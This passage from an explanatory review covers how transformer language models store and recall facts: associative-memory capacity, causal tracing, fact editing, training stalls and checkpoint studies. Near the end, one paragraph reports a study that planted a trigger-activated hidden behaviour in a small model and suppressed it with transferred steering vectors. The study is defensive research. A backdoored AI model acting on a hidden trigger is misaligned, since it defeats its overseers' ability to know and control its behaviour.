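which is Florence. The unembedding of a language model then does what we just did by eye. It takes the dot product of the result with every answer's vector, which gives Florence a score of 1 and Salzburg a score of 0.

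The method works because it multiplies each stored answer by the dot product of two vectors, one for that answer's subject and one for the subject in the question. Conti's vector is perpendicular to Mozart's, so its dot product is 1 with itself and 0 with Mozart's, and Mozart's fact adds nothing to the answer about Conti.

### A third fact causes interference

A plane has no third direction perpendicular to the first two, so a third composer must overlap with the others. Let Beethoven be (0.6, 0.8) and Bonn (−0.6, −0.8). Adding their outer product changes the rows of W to (−0.36, 0.52) and (0.52, −0.64). The result for Conti is now Florence plus 0.6 times Bonn. These are the scores:

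| Subject | Florence | Salzburg | Bonn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conti | **0.52** | −0.36 | −0.20 |
| Mozart | −0.64 | **0.52** | 0.20 |
| Beethoven | −0.20 | **0.20** | 0.04 |

The correct cities still score highest for Conti and Mozart, but by a smaller margin. For Beethoven, Salzburg scores highest, so the network returns a hallucinated birthplace.

The matrix is still large enough to store all three facts. With rows (−2, 1) and (1, −1), the right answers score 1, 1 and 0.4, and the best wrong answers score 0.4, 0.2 and −0.2. Adding outer products, often called the Hebbian rule, does not produce this matrix, but gradient descent can find one like it because it keeps adjusting the weights while a wrong answer scores too high.

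The same kind of matrix can also store statistical patterns, because in the matrix both facts and patterns are weighted links between vectors. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a construction by Bietti and colleagues that multiplies each outer product by the logarithm of the probability that one token follows another. In the Markov chain from the previous section, x, y and z follow y with probabilities of 10, 20 and 70 percent. Given y, the matrix returns scores of −2.3, −1.6 and −0.4, which softmax converts back into those probabilities.

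### Why many dimensions leave room for more facts

Two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions usually have a dot product of about 1/√d, positive or negative. Another fact interferes only through the overlap between the subjects times the overlap between the answers, which comes to about 1/d. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so N facts produce total interference of about

√N / d

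while the right answer scores about 1. With 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 facts, the interference is typically around 0.1.

*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) turns this reasoning into a theorem. With random vectors, the Hebbian rule very probably recalls all N facts if d² is larger than N times some power of log N. A matrix with d² numbers can therefore store d² facts, up to logarithmic factors. One-hot vectors, which have a single 1 and otherwise zeros, avoid interference but allow only d facts, because without superposition each subject needs its own dimension.

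Nichani and colleagues trained such matrices and found that N, the largest number of facts recalled with at least 99 percent accuracy, scaled as predicted, with d² proportional to N log N. They also proved that each weight needs only about log d bits, so the result doesn't require the extreme precision of Kajitsuka and Sato's construction.

The theorem requires every subject to have a different answer, which is not true of birthplaces. If a hundred other people in the memory were also born in Florence, each of their facts changes Florence's score by about 1/√d instead of 1/d, because the answers are identical. When there are only a few possible answers, a matrix of this kind may hold as few as about d facts.

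### The exact limit for a single matrix

Two groups worked out the constant in 2026. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for large d, a matrix can recall all N facts only up to the point where

d² = 2 N ln N

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026) independently found the same limit in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, using methods from statistical physics. Both studies assume random vectors and a different answer for each subject.

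The logarithm appears because the right answer must score higher than every wrong one. The wrong answers' scores are spread around zero with a standard deviation of about √N/d. The highest of N such scores is typically √(2 ln N) standard deviations above zero, or 4.3 when N is 10,000. Setting this highest score equal to 1, the score of the right answer, gives the formula.

For a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns, the formula gives a capacity of about 46,500 facts. The true number is probably higher, because the formula becomes accurate very slowly as the matrix grows, and Giorlandino and colleagues found that trained matrices of realistic size stored more than it predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the figure to about 67,000.

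The Hebbian rule needs d² to be about 8 N ln N, four times as much. The scores it gives right answers vary as widely as those it gives wrong answers, so with many facts, some right answers are bound to score too low. In the trained matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues examined, the scores of wrong answers kept their bell-shaped spread, but training had pushed the scores of right answers just above the highest of them. Barnfield and colleagues use a similar idea in their proof. They store every fact with the Hebbian rule, then use a small reserved part of the matrix to repair only the facts that came out wrong or nearly wrong.

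If each fact takes log₂ N bits, a matrix storing N facts at the limit holds 0.72 bits per entry, or 0.18 with the Hebbian rule. Allen-Zhu and Li's language models stored about 2 bits per parameter, but training could also adjust their embeddings, while the vectors here are fixed.

Barnfield and colleagues show that in a matrix loaded beyond the limit, the right answer can still rank above most of the others. This might be enough if a later layer narrows down the choice.

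### Feed-forward layers as memories

Nichani and colleagues proved that a feed-forward layer with m neurons (the numbers computed between its two matrices) can store about m × d facts, up to logarithmic factors. In their construction, the non-linear function makes the layer respond to a power of the overlap between subjects. Cubing, for example, shrinks an overlap of 0.1 to 0.001 but leaves the right subject's overlap with itself at 1, which removes much of the interference.

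This also helps when many facts share the same answer. Nichani and colleagues trained feed-forward layers to store facts with only 32 possible answers, and the number of facts stored still grew in proportion to m × d.

*MLPs are Hebbians* shows that, for the facts it stores, a feed-forward layer can be rewritten exactly as a sum of outer products, provided one measures the overlap between subjects after the first matrix and the non-linear function have transformed them. The paper also extends the theory to unevenly spread vectors, like those in real language models. Capacity falls when the subjects' or answers' vectors crowd together, because similar vectors interfere more.

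Inside a transformer, a feed-forward layer rarely receives a subject's exact vector, because attention mixes in a little of the surrounding text. The study inserted feed-forward layers that already held a complete set of facts into a one-layer transformer. The transformer recalled the facts reliably only when the right answers scored clearly higher than the alternatives, so that a slightly distorted input still produced the right answer. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) had already reported a trade-off between how many facts such a layer stores and how usable it is inside a transformer.

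If the facts sit in a separate layer, replacing that layer should replace the facts. *MLPs are Hebbians* tested this on a one-layer transformer trained on books and their authors. The researchers changed a tenth of the facts, built a new feed-forward layer and swapped it in without retraining the rest. The model scored 0.999, compared with 0.55 for the best existing editing method, on a scale where 1 means that every edited fact changed, even in reworded prompts, and every other fact stayed the same. The result is less surprising because the researchers had trained this transformer around a frozen layer of facts from the start.

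### Recalling facts with one transformer layer

In ordinary text, the model first has to find the subject and work out which fact is wanted. Nichani and colleagues studied a task in which each sequence contains one subject token and one relation token, such as "born in", at random positions among noise tokens. The model has to give the matching answer at the end. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts.

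A transformer with a single layer can provably recall every fact in a set if either its attention or its feed-forward part has enough parameters, roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The proofs for the two cases use different mechanisms.

In the first, attention alone recalls the fact. Each attention head attends to certain subjects and relations and ignores the noise. The head's output weights map a subject to the sum of all its answers, and a relation to the sum of all answers of that type. For example, "Conti" might map to Florence and the theorbo (the large lute he played), while "born in" maps to every birthplace in the data, including Salzburg. When the two sums are added, Florence scores two and the theorbo and Salzburg score one each, so the network returns Florence.

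This assumes that different relations never share answers. Conti worked in Vienna, so if the data also covered workplaces, his name would count toward Vienna. "Born in" would too if anyone in the data was born there, so Vienna would tie with Florence.

In the second mechanism, attention only adds the subject's vector to the relation's vector. The feed-forward layer then looks up the sum, so "Conti + born in" is a single key with its own answer. Attention must still be large enough to pick out the S subjects and R relations, but their number grows much more slowly than the number of facts.

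To test the theorems, Nichani and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes and searched for the most facts each could recall with at least 99 percent accuracy. That maximum grew in proportion to the total number of parameters. With 32 subjects and 32 relations, models could make up for a smaller feed-forward layer with more attention parameters, and vice versa, as long as attention did not become too small to find the right tokens. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models without feed-forward layers can store about 2 bits per parameter.

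### What gradient descent can reach

The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training on a limited amount of text finds them. *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings* (Vural, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can find such weights in a simpler task. A one-layer transformer with random, overlapping embeddings must find one marked token in a sequence and output the label paired with it. The paper analyses three steps of gradient descent, one small and then two large, on a finite set of sequences.

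When sequences were short, the model reached the best possible capacity, so the number of parameters it needed grew in proportion to the number of pairs. It needed little more data than it takes to see every pair once. Longer sequences contain more irrelevant tokens, whose overlaps make it harder for attention to learn which token matters, so the model needs more parameters or more data.

In one experiment with an attention-only model, sequence length grew to match the size of the vocabulary. With close to the minimum amount of data, the number of parameters needed grew roughly as the square of the number of pairs, so ten times as many pairs required about a hundred times as many parameters. With more data, they required about 26 times as many. Training for 16 passes through the data brought the requirement close to the optimum, so the short training in the main analysis accounts for some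 of the extra parameters. Behnia and colleagues' models also recalled facts later when sequences were longer.

### Tracing recall in pretrained models

Researchers had looked for memories of this kind in real language models before these theorems existed. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that a feed-forward layer has almost the same formula as an older type of artificial memory:

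output = f(x · k₁) v₁ + f(x · k₂) v₂ + … + f(x · k_m) v_m

Each neuron has a key, which responds to some pattern in the input, and a value, which the layer adds to its output in proportion to the key's response. The paper proposed that each value represents the tokens likely to follow the pattern.

If every fact needed its own neuron, however, a layer of width 1,000, which typically has 4,000 neurons, could store only 4,000 facts. The theory above allows more than ten times as many in a single 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. To store facts efficiently, a network has to spread each one over many neurons.

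Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where recall happens, using a method called causal tracing. It runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the first run, the model predicts Seattle, and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the second, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the prediction wrong.
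3. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector, to see how far this brings Seattle back.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single vector at the subject's last token in layer 15 of 48 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only what a feed-forward layer had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

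Meng and colleagues then treated the second matrix of one feed-forward layer as an associative memory and wrote new facts into it, such as that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their method, ROME, adds one outer product to the matrix, computed from two vectors. The first is the difference between the new answer and what the matrix currently returns. The second is the subject's key, adjusted to disturb other stored keys as little as possible. After such edits, the model gave the new answer to 99.8 percent of the edited questions in a standard test, up from 22.2 percent.

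Hase and colleagues showed in 2023 that editing layers other than those that tracing points to can also change a fact, so a successful edit does not prove that the original fact was in the edited layer. This discrepancy between tracing and editing prompted Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, to study how information moves through the network during recall. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. Their account has three steps.

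First, early feed-forward layers enrich the subject, building up a vector at the last token of its name that points to many related words. For the composer Ferruccio Busoni, the words closest to this vector in GPT-J included "music", "piano" and "composition". In GPT-2 XL, nearly half of the top 50 words for a subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off early feed-forward layers reduced this share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30 percent.

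Second, information about the relation, such as "is owned by", moves to the last position in the prompt. Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the predicted answer by 35 to 45 percent.

Third, attention in later layers extracts the answer from the subject's enriched vector. Blocking attention to the subject in these layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60 percent. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention layer's output pointed to the final answer more strongly than to any other word. Before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th in the subject's vector on average, so attention does more than copy the most prominent word.

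Some attention heads also seem to store facts. In 30 percent of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39 percent in GPT-J, the weights of a single head linked the subject's tokens to the answer. Geva and colleagues identified these links by translating weights into words, which is an approximate method.

Later work mostly treats this account as established. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) both describe feed-forward layers that combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into one feature and then add facts such as Jordan's sport, basketball. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that recall in Qwen-based models depends more on early attention layers.

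### Where the construction and real models differ

In both the toy construction and the pretrained models, attention moves information between positions, feed-forward layers can look up facts, and attention weights can store facts too. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer toy transformer and found that the first feed-forward layer mattered more for recall than the second. This is similar to GPT-2 XL, where early and middle layers matter for recall.

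In Nichani and colleagues' second mechanism, attention combines Conti with "born in" before the feed-forward layer looks up the answer. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J seem to use a different order, looking up many facts about the subject first and selecting one later. That is closer to the voting mechanism, in which a subject returns all its answers and the relation determines which one is selected, except that feed-forward layers do most of the first step. A single-layer model, where attention comes first, cannot look up facts about the subject before combining it with the relation.

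The theorems also make assumptions that pretrained models do not satisfy. They treat every name as a single token, but GPT-2 has to combine several tokens for most names before it can retrieve a fact. They also assume random, fixed embeddings, whereas real embeddings are clustered and change during training. In Basareh and colleagues' small transformers, the trained embeddings held most of the facts, which the theorems rule out by assumption. Nichani and colleagues leave open to what extent larger models use similar constructions, and *MLPs are Hebbians* has tested its theory only in one-layer transformers.

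## How recall forms during training

To recall where Conti was born, a language model needs attention that finds his name and weights that link the name to Florence. Gradient descent develops both from random starting values, but at different times. Researchers study the order by retraining small models under controlled conditions, and by testing checkpoints, which are copies of a large model saved at successive stages of training.

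### Three phases

Zucchet and colleagues trained a transformer with 44 million parameters on biographies of 64,000 invented people. Over 16,000 training steps, each person came up about 32 times, in a newly assembled biography each time. The loss on the six attributes passed through three phases:

1. It fell quickly to the no-knowledge baseline, as the model learned how common each answer is.
2. It stayed at the baseline, with accuracy near zero.
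3. It fell below the baseline as the model began to link people to their own attributes.

Limited capacity can't explain the stall in the second phase. The facts contain about 3.8 million bits, and the network could hold 88 million bits at 2 bits per parameter.

The stall lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, across populations of 4,000 to 256,000. Networks with 163 million and 400 million parameters went through the same phases. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations for the stall. The network may be stuck in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the parameters bring almost no improvement. Or it may need several biographies of the same person before there is enough evidence that the attributes belong to that person. They think the nearly proportional growth favours the second explanation, because each person comes up less often in a larger population.

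### Why missing attention blocks learning

Although the loss hardly moves during the stall, the network's attention changes a great deal. Zucchet and colleagues tested whether this matters with an experiment they call attention patching:

1. They trained a reference model and saved checkpoints along the way.
2. They started a second model from the same initial parameters and gave it the same biographies.
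3. In every layer, they replaced the second model's attention weights with those that one of the checkpoints computed for the same text. The rest of the second model trained as usual.

The second model did not stall when it used the reference model's attention from after the stall. Attention from later checkpoints during the stall helped progressively more, even though the reference model's loss barely changed over that period. However, attention from steps 500 and 1,000 was worse than attention from an untrained network.

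When the model gives the wrong city after "Conti was born in", gradient descent has to pass the correction back to the feed-forward layers at the end of the name, where the fact should be stored. Attention carries the correction back in proportion to the weight it gave each position. If it spreads its weight evenly over 20 tokens, the end of the name receives 5 percent of the correction, and most of the rest goes to words that appear in everyone's biography. Putting 80 percent of the weight there instead makes the correction 16 times stronger.

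Early in training, the network learns to attend to words such as "born in", which signal that a city should follow. This is enough to reach the baseline, but it draws attention away from the name, which would explain why the early checkpoints slowed learning. During the stall, attention to the name gradually rises.

The patching experiment gives stronger evidence than the measurements of attention, which are only correlational, because it changes attention directly. The result seems unlikely to come from information about particular people in the borrowed attention, since attention hardly changed when the researchers later trained the model on new people. A recurrent network, which passes information along the text without attention, also stalled, so the general difficulty seems to be linking the answer back to the name, whatever the mechanism.

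### A proof for a simpler model

Nichani and colleagues proved that a simplified attention model goes through a similar stall. They used the task from their storage experiments, in which the model must find a subject and a relation among noise tokens. To make the analysis possible, they removed the softmax from attention, gave all tokens perpendicular vectors and started the weights at small, uniform values. They also trained the model with gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

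The loss provably falls to zero eventually. But if there are many more subjects than relations, and enough different noise tokens, the model first reaches a stage where only its weights for relations have grown. Its weights for subjects are still close to zero, so its output depends only on the relation. For example, when prompted for the capital of France, it outputs the capital of a random country. Nichani and colleagues call this the hallucination stage.

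One experiment used 16 subjects and four relations with eight possible answers each. The loss started near ln 32 ≈ 3.5, the loss from guessing among all 32 answers. It stalled at ln 8 ≈ 2.1, the loss from guessing among the relation's eight answers without knowing which is correct, and then fell to zero.

The subject is the better clue because it narrows the 32 answers to four, while the relation narrows them to eight. But each relation appears in a quarter of the sequences and each subject in only a sixteenth, so the weights for relations receive a stronger signal.

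The theorem requires at least 128 subjects for this many relations and answers, so the stage also occurs outside the proof's conditions. Nichani and colleagues observed it again with ordinary softmax attention and random, overlapping vectors.

The proof uses gradient flow, which follows the average loss over all possible sequences, so the model never has too few examples of a subject, yet it still stalls. Having more subjects also weakens the signal about each one, which should lengthen the stall. The nearly proportional growth that Zucchet and colleagues found is therefore compatible with both explanations for the stall.

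### Uneven exposure shortens the stall

If attention to names works for everyone once the network has learned it, a few frequently mentioned people should be enough to teach it. Zucchet and colleagues tested this by making the person ranked i in frequency appear in proportion to

1 / i^α

Everyone appears equally often when α is 0, and the frequencies follow Zipf's law when α is 1. The stall was shortest when α was between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Higher values lengthened the stall again, probably because the network began to overfit to the most common people.

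After the stall, a more uneven distribution slows the network's learning about people who rarely appear in the data. The best distribution was more uneven when training was short or the population was large, because the stall then took up more of the training time.

A training schedule can avoid much of this trade-off. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model first on a small group of people, to develop attention quickly, and then on all 128,000 people equally. It reached 94.9 percent accuracy. For comparison, they trained a model on only 83,000 people throughout. It recalled 97.7 percent of those people's attributes, which is 63.3 percent of the attributes of all 128,000.

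*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), a later paper by Zucchet and other colleagues, reports that repetition also speeds up learning in a different recall task, as their theory predicts. Attention concentrated on the relevant tokens at the same time as recall appeared.

### False answers and forgotten facts

The model began giving confident false answers about unfamiliar people shortly after the stall, when it also began to learn facts about familiar ones. This fits the idea of an associative memory, in which an unfamiliar name overlaps with stored names and so returns parts of their answers. On average, the model was less confident about 16,000 people absent from its training data than about those in it, so its confidence gives some indication of whether an answer is false.

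When the model was trained on new people after the main training, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The damage was worse with more new people. Mixing in biographies of the original people helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial drop.

Attention remained stable throughout, so the damage probably occurred in the feed-forward layers. To check this, Zucchet and colleagues trained a small attention-free network on 8,192 random pairs and then on new pairs. It showed the same rapid forgetting.

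Further training was much less harmful when it used people whose facts the model had already partly learned. In one model's earlier training, 8,000 people had appeared eight times as often as the other 120,000. Further training on the 120,000 raised accuracy on them from 50 to nearly 70 percent, without the sudden collapse caused by training on new people.

Even after the collapse, the model answered some questions about the original people correctly. In the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues, models also kept traces of facts they seemed to have forgotten. In 54 cases where a model failed every question about an earlier fact, 69 percent of the answers gave the most recently learned fact instead. New facts can therefore displace old ones in a model's answers without erasing them.

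This kind of damage does not show up in the training loss. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the same documents 100 times. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, fell and then levelled off, but its factual recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. Davidson and colleagues similarly found that the loss fell smoothly while the abilities to recognize a fact and to produce it appeared at different times.

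### Practice makes memorization faster

A model trained on biographies may learn later facts faster because it has become better at modeling language. To rule this out, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, which contained no patterns to learn. The frequencies of the sequences followed Zipf's law. A sequence counted as memorized when the model predicted 90 percent of its bits correctly. This is verbatim memorization, but it requires the same kind of storage as an arbitrary fact.

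Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at roughly 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. This is lower than the 2 bits found with biographies and the 3.6 found with other random strings, though the training and the method of measuring capacity also differed.

The number of presentations a sequence needed fell with its rank k in frequency:

presentations needed ∝ 1 / k^α

The exponent α was about 0.7 in models with 12 layers and 0.85 in models with one. At 0.7, a sequence that appears a tenth as often as another needs only a fifth as many presentations, so the model memorizes it after about twice as many training steps instead of ten times as many. Models of all sizes followed nearly the same curve, but the curve extended to rarer sequences in larger models.

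Rare sequences reach the threshold later, when the model has already memorized many others, so practice could explain this pattern. To test this more directly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones halfway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but rose much faster than it had at the start. The largest one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorized some of the new sequences after a single presentation, though most needed more.

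To find out which part of the network had improved, the researchers combined two versions of a one-layer model:

1. They saved the model just before the switch, when it had memorized many of the original sequences.
2. They trained it on the new sequences, after which it could no longer recall the originals.
3. They put the old feed-forward part, or MLP, into the final model and kept the new attention.

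Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. The new attention came from a model that had lost those sequences, so the information about them must have come from the old MLP. But better than chance is a modest standard, and the result does not rule out that attention also stored some information.

Attention provides access to these memories in a way that also works for new sequences. Early in training, a simple classifier given the attention layer's output could identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences the model was processing with over 80 percent accuracy. With the MLP's output instead, accuracy stayed well below 50 percent. Nguyen and colleagues also froze the attention layer at various stages of training and trained only the MLP on new sequences. The more clearly the attention output distinguished the sequences, the better the MLP memorized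 them.

Individual attention heads had specialized in fixed positions. A head might always read the same few bits, however much of the sequence had appeared. The MLP then receives a consistent clue to the sequence's identity and does not have to learn a separate one for every position. More heads can pass on more of the sequence, which may be why larger models memorize faster. Nguyen and colleagues built a simplified associative memory to test this idea, and adding heads to it also sped up recovery after a switch.

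Like the model trained on biographies, these models developed reusable attention and stored the specific content in their feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues also found that new groups of people became easier to learn as training went on, at least until the learning rate became very low. But training on random bits leaves out the competition between facts and language patterns. Nguyen and colleagues suggest adding structured data to test whether this competition strengthens or weakens the effect of practice.

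### What checkpoints of real models show

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how new facts are learned by OLMo, a family of open language models with published training data and checkpoints. They resumed normal training from checkpoints that had processed 170 billion, 500 billion or 1.5 trillion tokens, and inserted 120 invented passages, for instance about a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 training steps apart.

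Each exposure raised the log probability of the right answer, but the gain then faded. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a model lost about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. Repeating a passage word for word produced larger gains than paraphrasing it, but those gains faded faster, and after 2,000 steps the two methods had similar results.

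Chang and colleagues infer from this that a model can learn a fact only if the fact recurs before the gain from the last exposure has disappeared. A fact that appears less often would never become probable enough to be the model's answer, however long training lasts, which helps explain why models fail to learn rare facts. They estimated the maximum interval between exposures by extending the fading curves, so its length is uncertain. Processing 128 sequences per step instead of 2,048 made the estimated interval much shorter.

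The gain per exposure was larger at 7 billion parameters than at 1 billion, which agrees with the finding that larger models memorize faster. But the gain did not grow between the early and late checkpoints, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' models kept improving with more training. This may be because even the earliest OLMo checkpoint had already developed the attention it needed.

The results that Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues report in *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) make this plausible. They tested a version of OLMo-7B on 160 well-known facts at 40 checkpoints, checking only the first token of each answer. Accuracy first reached 80 percent after about 105 billion training tokens when the answer was a place, a language or a sport, and after about 290 billion when it was a person's name. The right name was often among the ten most likely answers before it ranked first, so the model was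 making progress that accuracy did not show.

Hakimi and colleagues also traced which attention heads contributed to the model's output. Heads with a general role settled early, while those tied to specific answers kept changing until the end of training. Feed-forward layers were more stable. In the small biography model, by contrast, attention stayed stable while new facts disrupted the feed-forward layers. But the studies measured different things, and a layer can keep the same role while the facts stored in it change.

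When a model learns a fact also depends on the format of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tracked 230 facts across about 100 checkpoints of two OLMo-3 models, using six formats, including sentence completion, open questions and multiple choice. If a model drew on one shared store of facts, it should be able to retrieve a fact from one format in any other format it had learned to handle. In 48 percent of testable cases for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 50 percent for the larger one, the model could not do so by the expected checkpoint. Facts that a model could produce usually carried over to recognition tasks, but the reverse was less reliable. This fits Davidson and colleagues' finding that recognition comes first.

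Models may improve on some kinds of knowledge mainly late in training. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used eight models trained on web pages from different years to divide test questions into two groups. Answers in the stable group were about equally probable in every year's model, while those in the variable group changed in probability. Six other models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, had similar accuracy on both groups early in training. By the end, their accuracy was 7.3 points higher on the variable group, but the gap shrank to 1.4 points after the researchers controlled for several measures of difficulty. The tests were also multiple choice and included common sense and reasoning, so they provide only weak evidence about when factual recall develops.

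### Late in training or only at large size

Recall that appears "late" may require long training, or it may appear only in large models. Comparing finished models can make it hard to tell which is true, because larger models often train for longer. An ability may then seem to need a large network when a smaller one would have learned it with more training. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, the length of the stall depended more on the data than on the size of the network.

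Checkpoints from models of several sizes can separate the two meanings. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked four OLMo-2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, they measured how well three things predicted the model's choice: which country had appeared more often in the training text so far, which came first in the question, and which was larger.

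All four models first favoured the more frequently mentioned country and then chose according to the countries' positions in the question. The 32-billion-parameter model began to choose by actual size after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion. The models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters never did. A comparison of the four after 500 billion tokens would have suggested that the ability needs more than 13 billion parameters. By the end of training, the threshold would have appeared to lie between 7 and 13 billion.

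This task requires more than recall, because a model could know both areas and still fail to compare them. But it does show how an ability can appear late in one model's training and be absent from a smaller one.

The training data can also shift this threshold. Chan and colleagues trained models with only 163 million parameters on web text mixed with artificial sentences comparing areas. When these sentences made up 0.01 percent of the data, the models never learned to choose correctly. At 0.1 percent, they began to do so after about 2,500 steps, and at 1 percent within 1,000. The test questions used the same wording as the artificial sentences, so the models may have memorized some comparisons instead of recalling the areas.

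In these experiments, the models learned fastest when all countries appeared equally often, whereas uneven exposure had shortened the stall for biographies. This may be because larger countries tend to appear more often in ordinary text, so choosing the more common country is a useful shortcut that can delay learning the real answer. Biographies offer no such shortcut, since how often a person appears gives no clue to where that person was born.

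Even a study with many checkpoints can only show that a small model did not learn something within the training it received. The model might still learn it with more training, but that could take so long that the model's size would be a limit in practice, as it was for Gu and colleagues' 70-million-parameter model at low mixing ratios.

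## Checking whether a small-model result holds in a large model

Most controlled experiments on recall use models with fewer than 500 million parameters, while the largest open models have more than a trillion. Whether a small-model result holds in a large model depends partly on whether it is evidence for a behaviour, a scaling law, an internal mechanism or a numerical threshold. Each of these needs its own test in a large model.

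| Claim | Example from small models | Test in a large model | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Models struggle to use facts they have seen in only one wording | Teach the model new facts with equal exposure but more or less varied wording | Varied wording makes no difference |
| Scaling law | The frequency a fact needs falls as a power of model size | Fit the law to small models, predict the value for a larger one, then measure it | The measurement lies outside the predicted range |
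| Mechanism | Attention carries information from the name to the answer | Block that attention | Recall survives |
| Threshold | A model with 70 million parameters starts to recall biographies at a mixing ratio of about 0.3 | Repeat the measurement in the large model | The jump comes at a different ratio or not at all |

Researchers have run some of these tests. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied wording also helps models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Geva and colleagues blocked attention to the subject in a 6-billion-parameter model.

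One claim about a small model can hold in a large model even if the others don't. Two models may recall the same facts using different parts, so similar behaviour does not show that they share a mechanism. Thresholds are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on the training data as well as the model. For this reason, Gu and colleagues warn that a data mixture chosen with a small model may not suit a large one.

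### When two models share a mechanism

It is easy to say when two models behave alike, but harder to say when they contain the same mechanism. Training assigns jobs to attention heads more or less arbitrarily, so the third head in one model's fifth layer has no natural counterpart in another model. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which parts of two models can correspond. Applied to recall, they are:

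- Function: both parts do the same job, such as carrying a birthplace to the end of the sentence.
- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Position: they are in similar layers, counted either from the bottom or as a share of the network's depth.
- Relations: they work with similar parts, for example by reading what earlier feed-forward layers have added.
- Configuration: their weights or vectors have a similar geometric arrangement.

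Trott considers only the first of these strictly necessary. The others can strengthen the case that two parts are the same, and they can show where the models differ.

As a trial, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads could help join the pieces of a name such as Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, though the study did not test this. The study covered Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, each trained nine times with different random seeds. Trott gave every model the same ten English stories at 16 checkpoints and measured how much of each head's attention went to the previous token.

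In all four model sizes, heads that attend strongly to the previous token appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95 percent of the variation across all models and seeds. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier, more quickly and to a greater degree. The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest head was in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

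The agreement in timing is less impressive than it looks. Two curves that both start low and rise once will correlate strongly even if one rises somewhat later, and Trott tested only a few checkpoints after step 1,000. The study also measured where the heads attend but not what they contribute to the model's predictions, so it did not test the one necessary kind of correspondence. It is still a useful warning for work on recall, because if a head's layer can change with the random seed, finding recall in a different layer of a larger model does not show that the larger model works differently.

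### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make a strong case that findings from small models can transfer to large ones. They propose that any company releasing a leading AI model should also have to release a small "analog" of it, with 0.5 to 5 percent of the parameters and the same training data. Outside researchers could then study the analog and apply their findings to the large model.

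Their main evidence comes from steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal vectors to change its behaviour. In one study they describe, Oozeer and colleagues planted a hidden behaviour, set off by a trigger, in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. Oozeer's team then trained a small network to translate the vector for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. In both, the translated vector cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to under 5 percent. Lee and colleagues moved vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where they worked about as well as the larger model's own vectors.

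These results show that a fairly simple translation can map one model's representation of a general behaviour, such as refusing a request, onto that of a model of a different size. They provide little evidence about recall, because a steering vector changes a general tendency and does not retrieve a fact about one person. The largest model steered had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the models the proposal is about. Oozeer also co-wrote the proposal.

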